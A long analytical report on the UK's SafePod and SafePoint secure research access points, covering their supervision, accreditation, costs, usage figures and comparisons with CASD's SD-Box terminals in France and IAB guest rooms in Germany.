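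Reviewing footage afterwards protects data mainly by making people expect to be caught. This should strongly deter most researchers. SecureLab users who break the terms of access lose it immediately, and in serious cases permanently. They and their employers may also lose public research funding, and the laws covering ONS data provide for fines and imprisonment. A doctoral student who recorded a number instead of memorising it would be risking their thesis for little benefit.

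The same threat does much less to deter someone who needs only one look at the data. Someone paid by a newspaper to find a politician's medical record doesn't care about losing access next week, and may hope that the reviewer will fast-forward through the recording. Accreditation and project approval have to keep such people out, because recording the session won't stop them.

Watching sessions live could stop some breaches. *SafePoint Information and Application Procedures* (Lightfoot, 2025) mentions a CCTV service that data services can use to view and monitor activity. But someone would have to watch every session and be able to reach the coordinator at once, and paying for this would use up much of the money that a SafePod saves on travel. A weekly review is reasonable for records where one photograph would do limited harm, but harder to defend where a single glimpse could cause serious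 harm. Those more sensitive records are also the ones for which a watched room is easiest to justify.

An interviewee told Kendall and colleagues that data controllers would not have the resources to find these incidents without the network. A data service with a few hundred researchers spread across different universities could hardly set up its own cameras at each one.

### Who trusts whom

Grogan lists four principles that the network uses to describe its security. *Safe researcher* means users accept the agreement and pass the test. *Safe access* means a vetted coordinator manages the booth under the network's procedures. *Safe data* refers to the hardened computer and its encrypted connection. *Safe analysis* refers to the booth, with its controlled door and camera.

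The network's principles have names like those of the Five Safes, but the two sets differ. The network's *safe data* doesn't refer to how much detail the records contain, and its principles leave out projects and outputs because the data service decides on those. A SafePod therefore provides only part of the security, and the organisations involved depend on one another for the rest.

| Organisation | What it controls | What it has to take on trust |
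|---|---|---|
| Data service | Project approval, each booking, the trusted research environment, output checks | That the right person is in the booth and that its equipment is secure |
| SafePod Network | The booth's design, procedures, training, computer system and camera | That hosts follow the procedures and data services approve suitable people |
| Host | The building and the coordinators | That the booking is genuine and the network's equipment works as promised |

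Each organisation does the job it is best placed to do. A librarian in Dundee can compare a face with a passport but can't judge whether a regression table might identify a patient. The data service can judge that, but it is in another city and can't check the passport in person. The coordinator doesn't need to see any data and has no login for it. A dishonest coordinator could still let the wrong person in or tamper with the computer, since coordinators are the only people allowed into the locked area. The background check is meant to reduce that risk.

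Coordinators and researchers often work for the same university, so a junior member of the library staff may find it awkward to send away a professor who has left a passport at home. The network's fixed rule helps because the coordinator can say that the decision isn't theirs to make. Footage that the network controls also helps if it shows who went into the booth.

### One accreditation for every site

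Because the booths' design and procedures are standard, each data service needs only one inspection. If each of the six services had to inspect all 22 booths, they would need 132 inspections. RLUK, an association of research libraries, published the network's call for universities to host the booths just after the ONS had accredited SafePods.

This makes good sense for the physical booth, because the walls, locks and computer system are the same in Aberdeen and Exeter. An assessor who tried to break into one booth would learn about the others. The reasoning is weaker for the staff, because each host recruits its own coordinators and decides how many other jobs they do during a shift. An assessor who watches a careful check-in at one university learns little about how check-ins are done on a busy day at another.

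Data services could deal with this by accrediting the design once and then checking the staff from time to time, for example by sending someone to a few sites with a photocopied passport to see whether staff accept it. They could also compare the number of incidents recorded at each site. A site with none over several years might have unusually careful visitors, or it might be missing breaches, for example because a camera is pointing the wrong way.

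Standardisation is also harder with the SafePoint, because every host's room is different and the network has to approve each one.

### What outsiders can't check

A data owner who wants to examine the booth's security has to ask for most of the evidence. SafePod Network's *Policies* lists the main documents and shows which are public. Anyone can read the agreement for researchers and the governance statements on bookings and CCTV. The network has not published the summaries of the booth's physical security assessment and of its penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a computer system to find weaknesses. It also has not published the coordinators' manuals, the check-in checklist or the rules for vetting coordinators.

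Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help a burglar. Data services can presumably see more than the public before they join. But a university deciding whether to host a booth can't tell when the last test took place or whether it found anything serious, and neither can the people whose records researchers open there.

Outside companies provide parts of the system. The SafePod Network names Cisco Meraki as its supplier of CCTV services and Horisk Leslie Development as the company that handles its website and bookings. Buildingtalk, a trade publication, reports that the lock company Abloy supplied the door controls. These specialists probably do the work better than a small university team could, but a data service has to include them in its assessment. The booking system holds researchers' names and the times they will be in a booth. The footage may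 be more sensitive, because if the camera is sharp enough to show a phone, part of the screen may also be legible. The recording would then need the same protection as the data.

The network could answer many of these questions without helping an attacker. It could publish the date and scope of each test, who carried it out, how many serious problems they found and whether the network has fixed them. It could also publish the yearly number of infractions at each site and the share of sessions recorded on camera.

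## Choosing and paying for a booth, a desk or a portable unit

A university that wants to host supervised access can consider three of the network's products, but in late 2026 it can probably order only the SafePoint new. The network has finished its SafePod programme, and the SafePack does not appear to have launched. ADR UK's *Secure data access opportunity from the SafePod Network* (2025) announced that applications for the SafePoint opened in March 2025.

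### What each product leaves out

| | SafePod | SafePoint | SafePack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Prefabricated booth of one design | Host's own room, approved by the network | Researcher's office or home |
| Door | Controlled door, part of the booth | Room door that meets the network's standard, plus retractable barriers at the desk | None described |
| Coordinator | Yes | Yes | None described |
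| CCTV | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the case |
| Screen protection | Screen switches off when the door opens | Screen switches off when nothing moves at the desk | Yes, type not described |
| Location tracking | None described | None described | Yes |
| Users | One or two on one project | One to four, depending on the desk | Not stated |

A SafePoint has no walls of its own. It normally stands in the corner of a room, so that two walls and the desk's screen barrier surround the researcher. Lightfoot says the desk is about 1.6 metres high. If that includes the barrier, many adults standing next to it could see over the top, so the researcher's privacy would depend on who else can get into the room. The motion sensor helps when a researcher walks away and leaves the screen on, but it doesn't react to someone who comes up behind the researcher.

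Lightfoot's guide for applicants describes the SafePoint's security as similar to the SafePod's, which is more accurate than the SafePod Network's description of it as the same. The network has a separate physical security assessment for each product, and a data service that accepts SafePods still has to approve SafePoints. The ONS and the UK Data Service have approved them. A university whose researchers mostly use another data service should ask whether that service has approved SafePoints before applying for one.

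The SafePack gives up far more protection. It is a case containing the network's computer system, a camera, screen protection and location tracking. The researcher connects a keyboard, mouse, monitor and network cable to it. Nobody checks a passport at the start of the session, unless the network adds a step that it hasn't described. Location tracking would reveal if a researcher took the case abroad, but it can't show who is using it. The separate monitor is another weakness, because someone could attach a recording device to its cable, out of the camera's view. That would be harder at a desk where the cables run into a locked cupboard.

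The network's website shows a prototype of the SafePack and gives 2026 as the expected launch date. By early December 2026, the network had not publicly announced a launch or a price. It is unclear which data owners would accept the SafePack. Owners of Level 3 data already let researchers work from home without a camera if their employer has an AOC agreement. The SafePack would be most useful if it led owners of more restricted data to allow home access, or if data services accepted it in place of an AOC agreement.

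### Three SafePoint desks

| | SingleDesk | MultiDesk | MiniDesk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | One or two on one project | Up to two on each side, or four on one project | One |
| 34-inch monitors | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Width and depth | 2.3 × 1.1 m | 2.8 × 2.3 m | Not stated |
| Weight | 380 kg | 750 kg | Not stated |
| Adjustable height | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Indicative host contribution | £6,000 | £9,000, or £6,000 with enhanced funding | Not stated |

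The MultiDesk is two desks with a partition between them. Two projects can use it separately, or a team can lower the partition electronically and work together. At the standard contribution, it costs the host £4,500 per access point, compared with £6,000 for a SingleDesk. However, a team that lowers the partition uses both access points, and the desks' fixed height could exclude a wheelchair user or someone who has to stand to work. These drawbacks may outweigh the lower price for a host that plans to install only one piece of furniture.

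The MiniDesk seems to be a later addition, since Lightfoot's 2025 guide covers only the other two. It would suit a small room and a researcher who works alone, but its single monitor is a limitation for people who write code while looking at results. The network added a second monitor to the Nottingham SafePod because Mike Adkins, an education researcher there, asked for one.

### Three ways to pay for a SafePoint

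Most universities will probably want the subsidised route. The Economic and Social Research Council pays half the cost of the desk and all the running costs. In return, the host must let outside researchers use the desk. The contributions in the table apply to this route. The enhanced rate for a MultiDesk is available to a limited number of hosts that can show high demand and a need for teams to work together.

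Besides the contribution, the host pays for delivery, installation, VAT and any changes to the room. Lightfoot's guide is inconsistent about delivery and installation, because its appendix lists them among the things the grant covers. Until the network confirms otherwise in a quote, a university should assume it will pay for both. The host also needs the cash up front, because it pays the manufacturer's invoice within 30 days and then claims the grant from the University of St Andrews, which pays within 30 days of receiving the paperwork.

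The network's advisory board decides who gets a subsidised desk. It considers present and future demand at the university and nearby, whether research teams need to work together, and whether the location would widen access in the area. A university far from any existing booth may therefore have a good case even if few of its own staff use confidential data.

Researchers can also include a SafePoint in a research grant application to the research council. The desk then belongs to that project, and the host doesn't have to admit anyone else. The application must include delivery, installation and running costs for as long as the project needs the desk, though the university still pays for changes to the room. A MultiDesk needs a strong justification, such as three or four researchers working together.

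The purchase price covers running costs for two years, after which the host has to buy a two-year service agreement. A three-year project would apparently have to pay for a fourth year it doesn't need. Applicants should raise this when they ask the network for a quote, which they have to do well before the grant deadline.

A university can also buy a SafePoint outright for its own research. It pays for everything, including the two-year service agreements. The network must still approve the room, the types of data and the research topics. Lightfoot's guide mentions a two-year on-site warranty for the other two routes but not for this one, so a buyer should ask for it in writing. With an outright purchase or a research grant, the network orders the desk only after the university has paid in full.

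Exclusive use is rarely worth the extra cost. Outside researchers take up slots and staff time, but a desk reserved for one project stands empty whenever the team is teaching, writing or waiting for an output check. The network doesn't publish the running costs, so it is impossible to say how soon they would exceed the host's half of the desk's cost. Because the running costs recur every year, covering them may well be the more valuable part of the subsidy.

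The guide gives no end date for that subsidy. Grogan wrote in 2022 that the network had funding until 2026. ADR UK (2025) has since reported £168 million of new investment in the next phase of its programme, which makes continued support likely, but that sum covers the whole programme, not just the network. Before signing, a host should ask who would pay the running costs if the research council stopped.

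### What a SafePoint desk probably costs

The network gives prices only on request. If a £6,000 contribution covers half the price of a SingleDesk, the full price is about £12,000, and the same reasoning gives £18,000 for a MultiDesk. Both figures are inferences, and a contribution is not always half the price, because under the enhanced rate the host pays the same £6,000 for the larger desk.

Procurement records offer a partial check. The University of St Andrews, which runs the purchasing, estimated in a February 2024 tender notice, *Design & Manufacture of Safepoint Desks* (2024), that about 40 desks would cost £240,000 before VAT. The award it published that November was for £378,799.60, which is 58% more. That is about £9,470 a desk, including delivery and installation, if the network buys all 40.

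The average is well below £12,000, even though some of the 40 would presumably be MultiDesks, possibly because the host's contribution also goes towards hardware and furniture that the manufacturer doesn't supply. The contract price is a weak guide to what a desk should cost, because only one company, Paneltech, submitted a bid. Paneltech also makes the SafePods, according to SafePod Network's *Partners*.

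For a first budget, £12,000 is a reasonable estimate for a SingleDesk. VAT at 20% on that price would add £2,400 to the host's £6,000, making £8,400 before delivery, installation and work on the room. A firm quote should replace these figures before anyone signs.

### No public price for a SafePod

No public figure appears to exist for the price of one SafePod or the capital cost of all 24. The best-documented sum is a £1.5 million grant from the Economic and Social Research Council. University of St Andrews' *Funding available for remote access to sensitive data* (2017) announced the grant when the scheme was called the Micro Safe Settings Network. In April 2019 the university announced £1.5 million again, under the scheme's present name. This may well be the same award, since the amount, funder and purpose are the same.

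The £1.5 million grant was for creating and managing the network, including staff and computer systems as well as booths, so dividing it by the 24 booths (£62,500 each) does not give the price of a booth. The grant also came years before the last booths were installed, and later funding may have paid for some of them.

An even less useful figure comes from a one-line news item that the SafePod Network posted in July 2023, "Grants up to £175,000 available". The item doesn't mention booths and could easily refer to grants for research projects, so the figure shouldn't be taken as the price of a SafePod.

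A university that wants a SafePod now will probably have to take over a used one. SafePod Network's undated notice, *Opportunity to host a SafePod*, offers a booth for relocation but gives no price. The network's list of sites was changing in early 2026, so booths may already be moving between hosts. A university considering one should ask who pays to dismantle, transport and rebuild the booth, and whether its equipment is still under warranty.

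### What the host provides

The SafePod Network tells prospective hosts that a SafePod needs minimal resources to manage and operate. Grogan, however, describes the installation at Nottingham as a significant project management challenge that involved senior academics, IT and network security staff, electricians, fire and safety officers, the estates department and the library. After installation, the main continuing cost was staff.

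The network's description is fair about the equipment, but the host has to provide staff. According to SafePod Network's *Major benefits of the SPN*, the network supplies and maintains the booth's equipment and computer system, and makes the arrangements with each data service. The host of a SafePoint must appoint a senior person with overall responsibility and a team of coordinators, whose vetting includes a criminal records check. One coordinator is not enough, because the access point would have to close whenever that person was on holiday or sick.

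Someone has to be available whenever a SafePod is open, which can mean 30 hours a week or more, even if check-in and departure take only a few minutes each. The University of Nottingham opens its SafePod from 9.30am to 4pm on weekdays, and University of St Andrews' *SafePod* gives hours of 10am to 4pm. Nottingham's booth is next to the library's lending desk, where staff are probably on duty anyway. A university that puts its booth in a quiet building on the edge of campus could end up paying someone who spends most of the day waiting for users.

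Floor space can also be misleading. A SafePod covers almost 9 square metres and a SingleDesk only 2.5, but a SafePod has its own walls and can stand on an open library floor, while a SafePoint needs a suitable room. If the only suitable room is a 15-square-metre office, the SingleDesk takes up more of the building than a SafePod would. The estates department should also check the floor and the route to the room, since a MultiDesk weighs as much as a small car.

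According to Lightfoot, the SafePoint needs only a suitable room, a network socket and a power socket. It should involve less building work than a SafePod. But finding a suitable room may take longer than the rest of the installation, and vetting, training and rotas are still necessary.

Hosting a SafePod or a SafePoint is convenient for the host's own researchers. With the network's approval, the host can also use it for confidential data from its own projects, such as interviews with victims of crime. That could fill some of the empty slots.

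### The hub at the London School of Economics

The first SafePoints opened on 20 January 2026 on the fourth floor of the library of the London School of Economics (LSE) (ADR UK, 2026). The hub has two SingleDesks and one MultiDesk, which provide four access points. At full capacity, eight people could work there on four projects. If a team of four lowers the MultiDesk's partition, only the two SingleDesks remain for other projects.

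The LSE has not published what it paid. At the standard contributions, the same three desks would cost a host £21,000, or £18,000 if it qualified for the enhanced rate on the MultiDesk. VAT on the inferred full price of £42,000 would add £8,400. A similar hub might therefore cost its host a little under £30,000, or about £7,400 per access point, before delivery, installation and changes to the room. The network can build a partition to separate a hub from the rest of a larger room, at extra cost.

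The desks cover about 11.5 square metres, excluding the space to walk around them, while four SafePods would cover more than 35. The staff saving is probably bigger, because one coordinator can check people in at all four access points and the host needs one rota instead of four. A second or third desk therefore adds much less to the running of the service than the first.

Two colleagues in a SafePod can talk about their results, but in a hub the people at the next desk may be working on another project and have no right to hear about those results. The screen barriers don't block sound, so a hub needs a rule about talking, and teams that need to discuss their data might have to book when the other desks are free.

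At launch, researchers could use the hub for data from the ONS, the UK Data Service, the Scottish Government and the Luxembourg Income Study, according to the SafePod Network. The SAIL Databank and the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics, which have both offered access through SafePods, were not on the list. They may join later, but until then a criminologist working with Welsh records might not be able to use London's newest access point.

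The hub opened ten months after the network invited applications, and nearly 15 months after St Andrews signed the contract for about 40 desks. The first installation of a new product is often slow, and a single desk should be quicker. Even so, a university that needs access for a project starting next term should book a booth at another institution while it applies for its own.

### Which to install

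For a university with a spare room and a steady group of users, a subsidised SingleDesk is the best first choice. It costs the least of the desks with a known contribution, and its adjustable height lets more people use it. A MultiDesk is better where two projects often want the same slot or where teams of three or four need to see the same results. A large university with both kinds of demand could combine the two, as the LSE does. The MiniDesk makes sense mainly when the room is too small for anything else and the quote is well below the SingleDesk's.

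A relocated SafePod is worth pursuing if the university has open floor space but no suitable room, or if its researchers need data that are available from SafePods but not SafePoints. It also suits pairs of researchers who need to talk while they work. Planning a project around one would be unwise before the network has confirmed that a booth is available.

The SafePack may eventually help universities that have scattered researchers and too little demand to justify a rota. They shouldn't budget for it until the network publishes a price and at least one data service lists the datasets researchers may open with it.

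Some universities should not install an access point at all. Researchers can book any SafePod in the network, and every subsidised SafePoint has to admit outsiders. If a SafePod or SafePoint half an hour away has free slots, paying for a few dozen train tickets a year is likely to be cheaper than training a team of coordinators. A university whose researchers mostly want Level 2 or 3 data would do better to put the effort into an AOC agreement.

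## Measuring use and the cost of a session

Most of the cost of a booth or desk stays the same whether researchers use it once a month or every day. The cost of each session therefore depends mainly on the number of bookings, which the SafePod Network doesn't publish regularly. Its last public total dates from December 2023. The best newer evidence comes from the network's page thanking its coordinators.

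### Which booths are busy

SafePod Network's *Coordinator awards* lists how many bookings each coordinator has completed. The page is undated, but some coordinators have five years' service in a network that opened in September 2021, so it is probably from autumn 2026. The 109 coordinators listed work at 22 universities and have handled about 4,780 bookings in total.

Five universities account for half of those bookings: the London School of Economics (617), Glasgow Caledonian (549), Cambridge (434), Nottingham (388) and Dundee (380). Eight universities have fewer than 100 each, including Ulster with 24 and Aberdeen with 4. Judging by how long their longest-serving coordinators have been in the role, the LSE has averaged between two and three bookings a week, and Glasgow Caledonian about two. The LSE's count may include its new SafePoint desks.

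The true figures are probably higher, because coordinators choose whether to appear on the page, they need at least a year's service, and those who have left are presumably missing. The gap may be large in Aberdeen, where the count is four visits by everyone in the city over three years. That is hard to reconcile with what Yu Aoki, who works there, told a webinar in April 2024. According to SCADR, she said that having a SafePod nearby was "life changing". The figures could also be too high, because two coordinators might each count the same booking if one checks the researcher in and the other checks them out.

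### The 2023 totals

In 2023 the network averaged about 350 bookings a quarter. Lightfoot reported that it had 23 SafePods, 450 registered researchers and 160 coordinators at the end of that year. That is about 15 bookings per SafePod per quarter, or a little over one a week, and about three a year for each registered researcher.

The average per booth is slightly too low, because several booths were open for only part of the year. SafePod Network announced openings at the Highlands and Islands in April, Aberdeen in July, Manchester in August and Warwick in November, and the last of the 23 booths was installed in December. If each booth is counted only for the months it was open, there were about 20 booths on average, with 18 bookings each a quarter, or 1.4 a week. Even if every booking lasted a whole day, a typical booth would have been empty on more than three weekdays out of five.

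The coordinators' work is spread just as thinly. With 1,400 bookings a year, each of the 160 coordinators would have handled about nine a year. The median coordinator on the awards page has completed 27 bookings in total, and six have completed none. The host still has to vet and train all of them. Someone who checks a passport every six weeks is also more likely to forget a step than someone who does it every day, which makes the network's checklist more important.

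We can't tell from the awards page whether use has grown since 2023. At a steady 350 bookings a quarter, there would have been about 5,250 from the start of 2023 to September 2026, plus those from the first 16 months. The page's total of 4,780 fits steady use, but it also fits strong growth if the coordinators missing from the page handled a large share of bookings.

### Bookings and ONS logins

The ONS's Secure Research Service is much busier than the SafePods, which averaged about 117 bookings a month in 2023. According to Kendall and colleagues, the service had 5,705 accredited users in July 2024, almost 40% more than in April 2021, and recorded 6,805 logins in May 2024.

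That makes 58 logins for every booking, but logins and bookings are different units. A login is a single connection, and a researcher may make several in a day, for example after lunch or when the connection drops. A booking reserves a booth for a morning, an afternoon or a whole day, however often the researcher logs in. The ONS figure also includes government users and people connecting from every permitted location, including SafePods. Some SafePod bookings are for other services' data. Kendall and colleagues removed some outliers from the login records and warn that the records have gaps.

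If a day's work involves five logins, the ONS figure roughly converts to 1,360 days of work in the month. SafePods would account for only about 9% of those days, even if every booking had been a full day on ONS data. At two logins a day, their share would be about 3%. Evidently, nearly all work on ONS data happens outside SafePods.

The ONS figures also make three bookings a year per registered researcher look less odd. Accredited ONS users averaged only 1.2 logins in May 2024, so many of them probably didn't log in at all that month. Researchers stay registered while they wait for data, teach or write up their results, and SafePod users presumably do the same.

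### What a session costs

This estimate uses a SafePoint SingleDesk at its inferred full price of £12,000, or £2,400 a year over five years. The desk is open for 48 weeks a year. The estimate excludes VAT, delivery, installation and work on the room.

The second assumption is that each visit takes 30 minutes of a coordinator's time, at £25 an hour including the employer's costs. Under SafePod Network's booking terms, the coordinator checks identification, gives out the locker code and, on a first visit, provides an induction. At a SafePoint, the researcher also gets a wearable Bluetooth tag that switches the monitors off when they leave the desk. Half an hour should cover these tasks and the departure checks, but not a long wait for a late researcher.

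Running costs are the weakest assumption, because the network doesn't publish them. The table shows results for both £2,000 and £5,000 a year. The last column uses the lower figure but assumes the host pays a coordinator for the whole of a six-and-a-half-hour slot, as it might if the coordinator had no other work to do there.

| Bookings a week | Running costs of £2,000 | Running costs of £5,000 | Running costs of £2,000, coordinator paid for the whole slot |
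|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £104 | £167 | £254 |
| 2 | £58 | £90 | £208 |
| 3 | £43 | £64 | £193 |
| 5 | £31 | £43 | £181 |

In the first column, going from one booking a week to five cuts the cost of a session by 70%, and more than half of that saving comes from the second booking. Staffing affects the cost more than the price of the desk does. A host that has to pay someone to wait spends more per session at five bookings a week than a host with a staffed library counter spends at one booking a week.

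A host with a subsidised desk pays only for half the desk and the coordinator's time. At one booking a week and £2,000 of running costs, the host pays about £38 of the £104 cost. The university can therefore afford a little-used desk, but the research council still pays the other £67 or so.

### Compared with a trip to a safe room

Suppose a researcher's time is worth £30 an hour. For someone who lives 90 minutes from a safe room and pays £60 for a return ticket, a day's visit costs £150 in fares and travel time. For someone in Aberdeen, a day at the ONS safe room near Fareham might require a £250 fare, a £100 hotel room and 12 hours of travelling, or £710 altogether. Staying for four days would reduce that to about £250 a day.

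A local desk is therefore cheaper than the long trip even at one booking a week, unless the host has to pay for a coordinator's whole day and the researcher would otherwise have stayed for several days. The desk is cheaper than the 90-minute journey only if its staff have other work and its running costs are fairly low. These figures assume that the researcher works at the host university. Lightfoot says many researchers live within an hour of a SafePod, and travelling an hour each way would add £60 of their time plus the fare.

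A desk with £2,000 of running costs pays for itself if it replaces seven one-day trips from Aberdeen a year, or 32 of the shorter trips. That is easy for a remote university to achieve but fairly hard for one near a safe room. The calculation counts only trips that researchers would otherwise have made. If a researcher couldn't have afforded the journey, the booth saved no travel costs but made a study possible, and the value of that depends on the study.

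The programme's evaluation doesn't settle the question either. Kendall and colleagues estimate that ADR UK as a whole produced £5.05 of benefits for every £1 it cost, with a range from £4.56 to £21.20 under different assumptions. More than 92% of the benefits come from datasets that the programme funded or helped to create. Nearly all the rest come from savings by a dedicated team that links records, and the remainder from events, PhDs and training courses. The evaluation doesn't list avoided travel or SafePod sessions among the benefits. Researchers need access to use the datasets, so the access routes deserve some of the credit, but the evaluation doesn't estimate their share. A university therefore shouldn't use the £5.05 figure in a business case for a SafePod.

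### Why use is modest

The most obvious possible explanation for the booths' low use is home and office access. Researchers whose employers have an AOC agreement can use much of the ONS's data without going to a booth. If these agreements were the main reason for the low use, booths should be used least in the regions with the most agreements. The table combines ADR UK's regional figures with the bookings on the awards page.

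| Region | AOC agreements | Universities on the awards page | Bookings per university |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 67 | 1 | 617 |
| South East | 24 | 1 | 282 |
| North West | 10 | 4 | 133 |
| Scotland | 10 | 4 | 246 |
| South West | 9 | 3 | 169 |
| East of England | 8 | 1 | 434 |
| Yorkshire and Humber | 7 | 2 | 172 |
| North East | 5 | 2 | 92 |
| West Midlands | 5 | 1 | 160 |
| Northern Ireland | 4 | 1 | 24 |
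| East Midlands | 3 | 2 | 358 |

The regions mostly don't show the expected pattern of more agreements and quieter booths. London has by far the most agreements and the busiest site, while Northern Ireland and the North East have few agreements and quiet booths. Only the East Midlands fits the pattern well. This is a crude test, because regions with many researchers tend to have both more agreements and more bookings, and the booths opened at different times. Home access must still take away some bookings, but it doesn't explain why some booths are so much busier than others.

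In Northern Ireland, the limited range of data available may be a better explanation. ADR UK's list of data services available through SafePods includes the region's health service but not its statistics agency. A researcher in Belfast who wants the agency's records may have little reason to book the SafePod at Ulster.

Slow approval affects every route. Most researchers who answered the evaluation's survey said getting access to data took at least four to six months, and interviewees said waits of more than a year weren't uncommon for new projects. The SAIL Databank averaged about eight weeks from the start of an application, excluding the two pandemic years. These delays reduce total research but can't explain why so little of it happens in booths, since people who work from home have to wait too.

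Waits for data access help to explain why new booths start slowly. A researcher who applied for data when the Warwick booth opened in November 2023, and waited six months, couldn't have used the booth until May 2024. UK Data Service's *Annual Report* (2025) gives a 64% cut in the average time to access sensitive data in 2024–25. Faster access could increase demand for booths, but the service also simplified its home working applications, which could lead some researchers to work from home instead.

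Opening hours probably put off more people than the booking figures can show. Mike Adkins, the Nottingham education researcher, told Grogan that the long weekday slots were a small inconvenience, but he had a booth on campus and large projects that needed the data. The slots may make a booth unusable for a lecturer with two free hours on a Tuesday evening. That lecturer could log in from home for ten minutes to see whether a model had finished running, but the same check at a booth requires a booking, the data service's approval and a passport. One respondent to the evaluation's survey also complained that the ONS server restarts every week, which hampers complex modelling. Someone who visits a booth every fortnight could return to find a long calculation interrupted.

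The limit of one project per booth can't explain low use, because it turns people away only when a booth is already booked. ADR UK says that research critical to society and the economy gets priority when necessary, but at 1.4 bookings a week, bookings should rarely clash. The limit could matter at the LSE, where two or three bookings a week may well fall on the same days. At any booth, it also excludes teams of three who want to look at their results together.

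The most likely explanation is that few researchers need a supervised room. Most ONS datasets are available remotely, and even the programme's flagship datasets have few users. Kendall and colleagues found 291 ONS users of these datasets in July 2024, down from 335 in April 2021. Longer hours or faster approval would help these researchers but would not fill 20 booths five days a week.

### Whether demand is rising

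The network's own account is more optimistic. Lightfoot told UK Data Service in 2022 that registrations and bookings were rising every month, and at the end of 2023 reported a steady increase since the launch. ADR UK presented the SafePoint as a response to growing demand. These claims may be true, but the network was opening new booths throughout that period, so total bookings would have risen even if each booth had been no busier.

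Hosts' decisions about their own money and space are better evidence of demand. The LSE, which has the most bookings on the awards page, chose to add SafePoints, and Aston University signed up for a SafePod. But two earlier sites had dropped off SafePod Network's list of live services by March 2026. This suggests strong demand in a few places more than it suggests growth everywhere.

Low average use is also a poor reason to close a booth whose users have no other way to reach the data. Ten researchers who each come four times a year fill less than one slot a week, yet without the booth all ten might have to travel or give up their projects. A booth whose visitors could all have worked from home is much harder to justify, even if it is busier. The network could tell the two apart by asking on the booking form where users would have done the work if the booth didn't exist.

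## How other countries certify local access points

CASD, the French centre for secure data access, had 1,417 access points in operation, according to its director's paper *Données sensibles pour la recherche scientifique* (Gadouche, 2025). The SafePod Network had 22 bookable booths in March 2026. CASD has many more mainly because it certifies a terminal that fits on a desk, while the SafePod Network certifies a whole room and needs somebody to check who goes in.

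A data service can certify a device, a room or an organisation. For a device, it checks the equipment and the person who logs in, wherever the device is. For a room, it checks the walls, the door and the people who enter. When it certifies an organisation, as the ONS does with AOC, it trusts that organisation to choose suitable rooms and computers. Most countries mix these methods but differ in which one they rely on most.

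### A sealed terminal in France

INSEE, the French statistical office, created CASD in 2010. Before deciding how researchers would connect, CASD's staff visited similar centres elsewhere in Europe. They soon ruled out software on the researcher's own computer, which they considered unsafe, invasive and expensive. CASD's paper *SD-Box* adds that fitting fingerprint and card readers to computers managed by many different IT departments could have become very difficult.

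The SD-Box is a custom-designed terminal with a built-in card reader and fingerprint reader. The host supplies a screen, keyboard, mouse, power and an internet connection. The box stays on all the time, installs updates automatically and holds no data.

CASD's *Guide utilisateur* (2026) describes how a new user enrols. After the data owner approves the project, the user attends a video session of about three hours on the law, the security rules and output checks, which ends with a ten-question quiz. The user then goes to CASD's offices near Paris to give fingerprints and collect a smart card. CASD stores the fingerprints in encrypted form, and only the card holds the key, so CASD staff can't read them. Enrolment lasts six years.

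To start work, the user inserts the card, types a PIN and puts a finger on the reader. Removing the card closes the connection but leaves any calculation running, and the user can resume the session from any SD-Box. Users can therefore check on a long calculation in a couple of minutes, without booking.

The visit to collect the card is a burden for researchers abroad, who had 210 terminals in 18 countries at the end of 2024. CASD tested remote enrolment in 2023 and was still working on the rules for it a year later, according to Silberman in CASD's annual report, *Rapport d'activité 2024*. The 2026 guide still requires the visit.

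CASD also requires a contract with the host that names the site of each terminal. The office must be lockable, and the screen must be visible only to the user. Users may not photograph the screen, even to show an error message, unless CASD asks them to in writing. Nobody watches the office, so CASD depends on the user to follow these rules and on the host to provide a suitable place.

The contract lets CASD inspect, and an undated CASD notice, *Visits to SD-Box hosting sites*, announced visits to some hosts to check where the terminals stand, which way the screens face and whether anyone has tampered with the boxes. A team inspecting two terminals a day would need about 700 working days to see them all, though it could go faster where one building has several. The SafePod Network could visit all its booths in a month.

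CASD offers a package for health data that includes session recording. The recording is presumably of the screen, since CASD doesn't describe a camera on the box. Silberman reports that in 2024 CASD was also testing software to analyse videos of sessions. A SafePod's camera films the researcher. It might miss someone looking up a politician's record, which a screen recording could show, but a screen recording couldn't show that person taking out a phone.

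### What the terminals cost and how many people use them

The institution that funds the project pays for access, and another institution can pay for the terminal. At the subsidised research rates in CASD's *Price List*, which date from January 2023, an SD-Box costs €37 a month. The standard package costs €253 a month and includes one user, a small server and 20 output checks over the life of the project. One researcher with one terminal costs €3,480 a year, including €444 for the terminal. A second user on the same project adds €468 a year. Session recording and the other health data measures cost €32 a month for each user.

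These fees cover only part of CASD's running costs. But a host pays only €827 if it loses a terminal, and it doesn't have to pay a coordinator. At a SafePoint, the desk alone costs about £2,400 a year at the inferred price, excluding staff time for checking passports.

The number of terminals has more than doubled from 652 in 2020. CASD had 1,956 active user accounts in May 2025, or about 1.4 per terminal. The SafePod Network had about 20 registered researchers per booth at the end of 2023. A booth needs many users to justify its floor space and staff, but a terminal can be worthwhile for one researcher who uses it every day.

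CASD's terminals let users access health, tax and criminal conviction records from ordinary offices. HMRC, by contrast, still required a physical room in 2024. The French system suggests that strong identity checks can persuade cautious data owners not to require a supervised room, though differences in law and habit may explain part of the contrast.

Meta has also used it for its own data. The company wanted an independent, experienced European organisation, and in 2023 it contracted CASD for a pilot with Facebook data. A second contract, in 2024, covered up to seven projects with Instagram data. Gadouche describes the projects as research on well-being, particularly among teenagers, and lists SD-Boxes in Canada, Australia and the United States.

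CASD publishes more about its audits than the SafePod Network does. The security company Orange Cyberdefense carried out a technical audit in July 2024, which confirmed a very good level of security according to Silberman, though this is CASD's own summary. CASD's *Information security certification ISO 27001* says that its certificate under this international standard covers the fingerprint check and the encrypted connection from the terminals. Such audits can reveal weaknesses in the box or the network, but not how often users photograph the screen.

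### Guest rooms in Germany

The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, holds social security records on workers and firms. Its research data centre (RDC) used to admit researchers only in Nuremberg. Researchers can now also access the data from guest rooms at partner institutions, an arrangement the IAB calls "RDC-in-RDC". Each guest room must meet the same security criteria as the one in Nuremberg, and the partner does not store or process the data.

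IAB's *Contact details for FDZ locations* lists 21 sites, 6 in Germany and 15 abroad. Some are very small, such as LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, which offers one desk. Researchers get their account details by email and half of their first password by post, so someone who reads the email still can't log in. They have to book, and IAB's *On-site visits* warns that there isn't room for everyone who asks.

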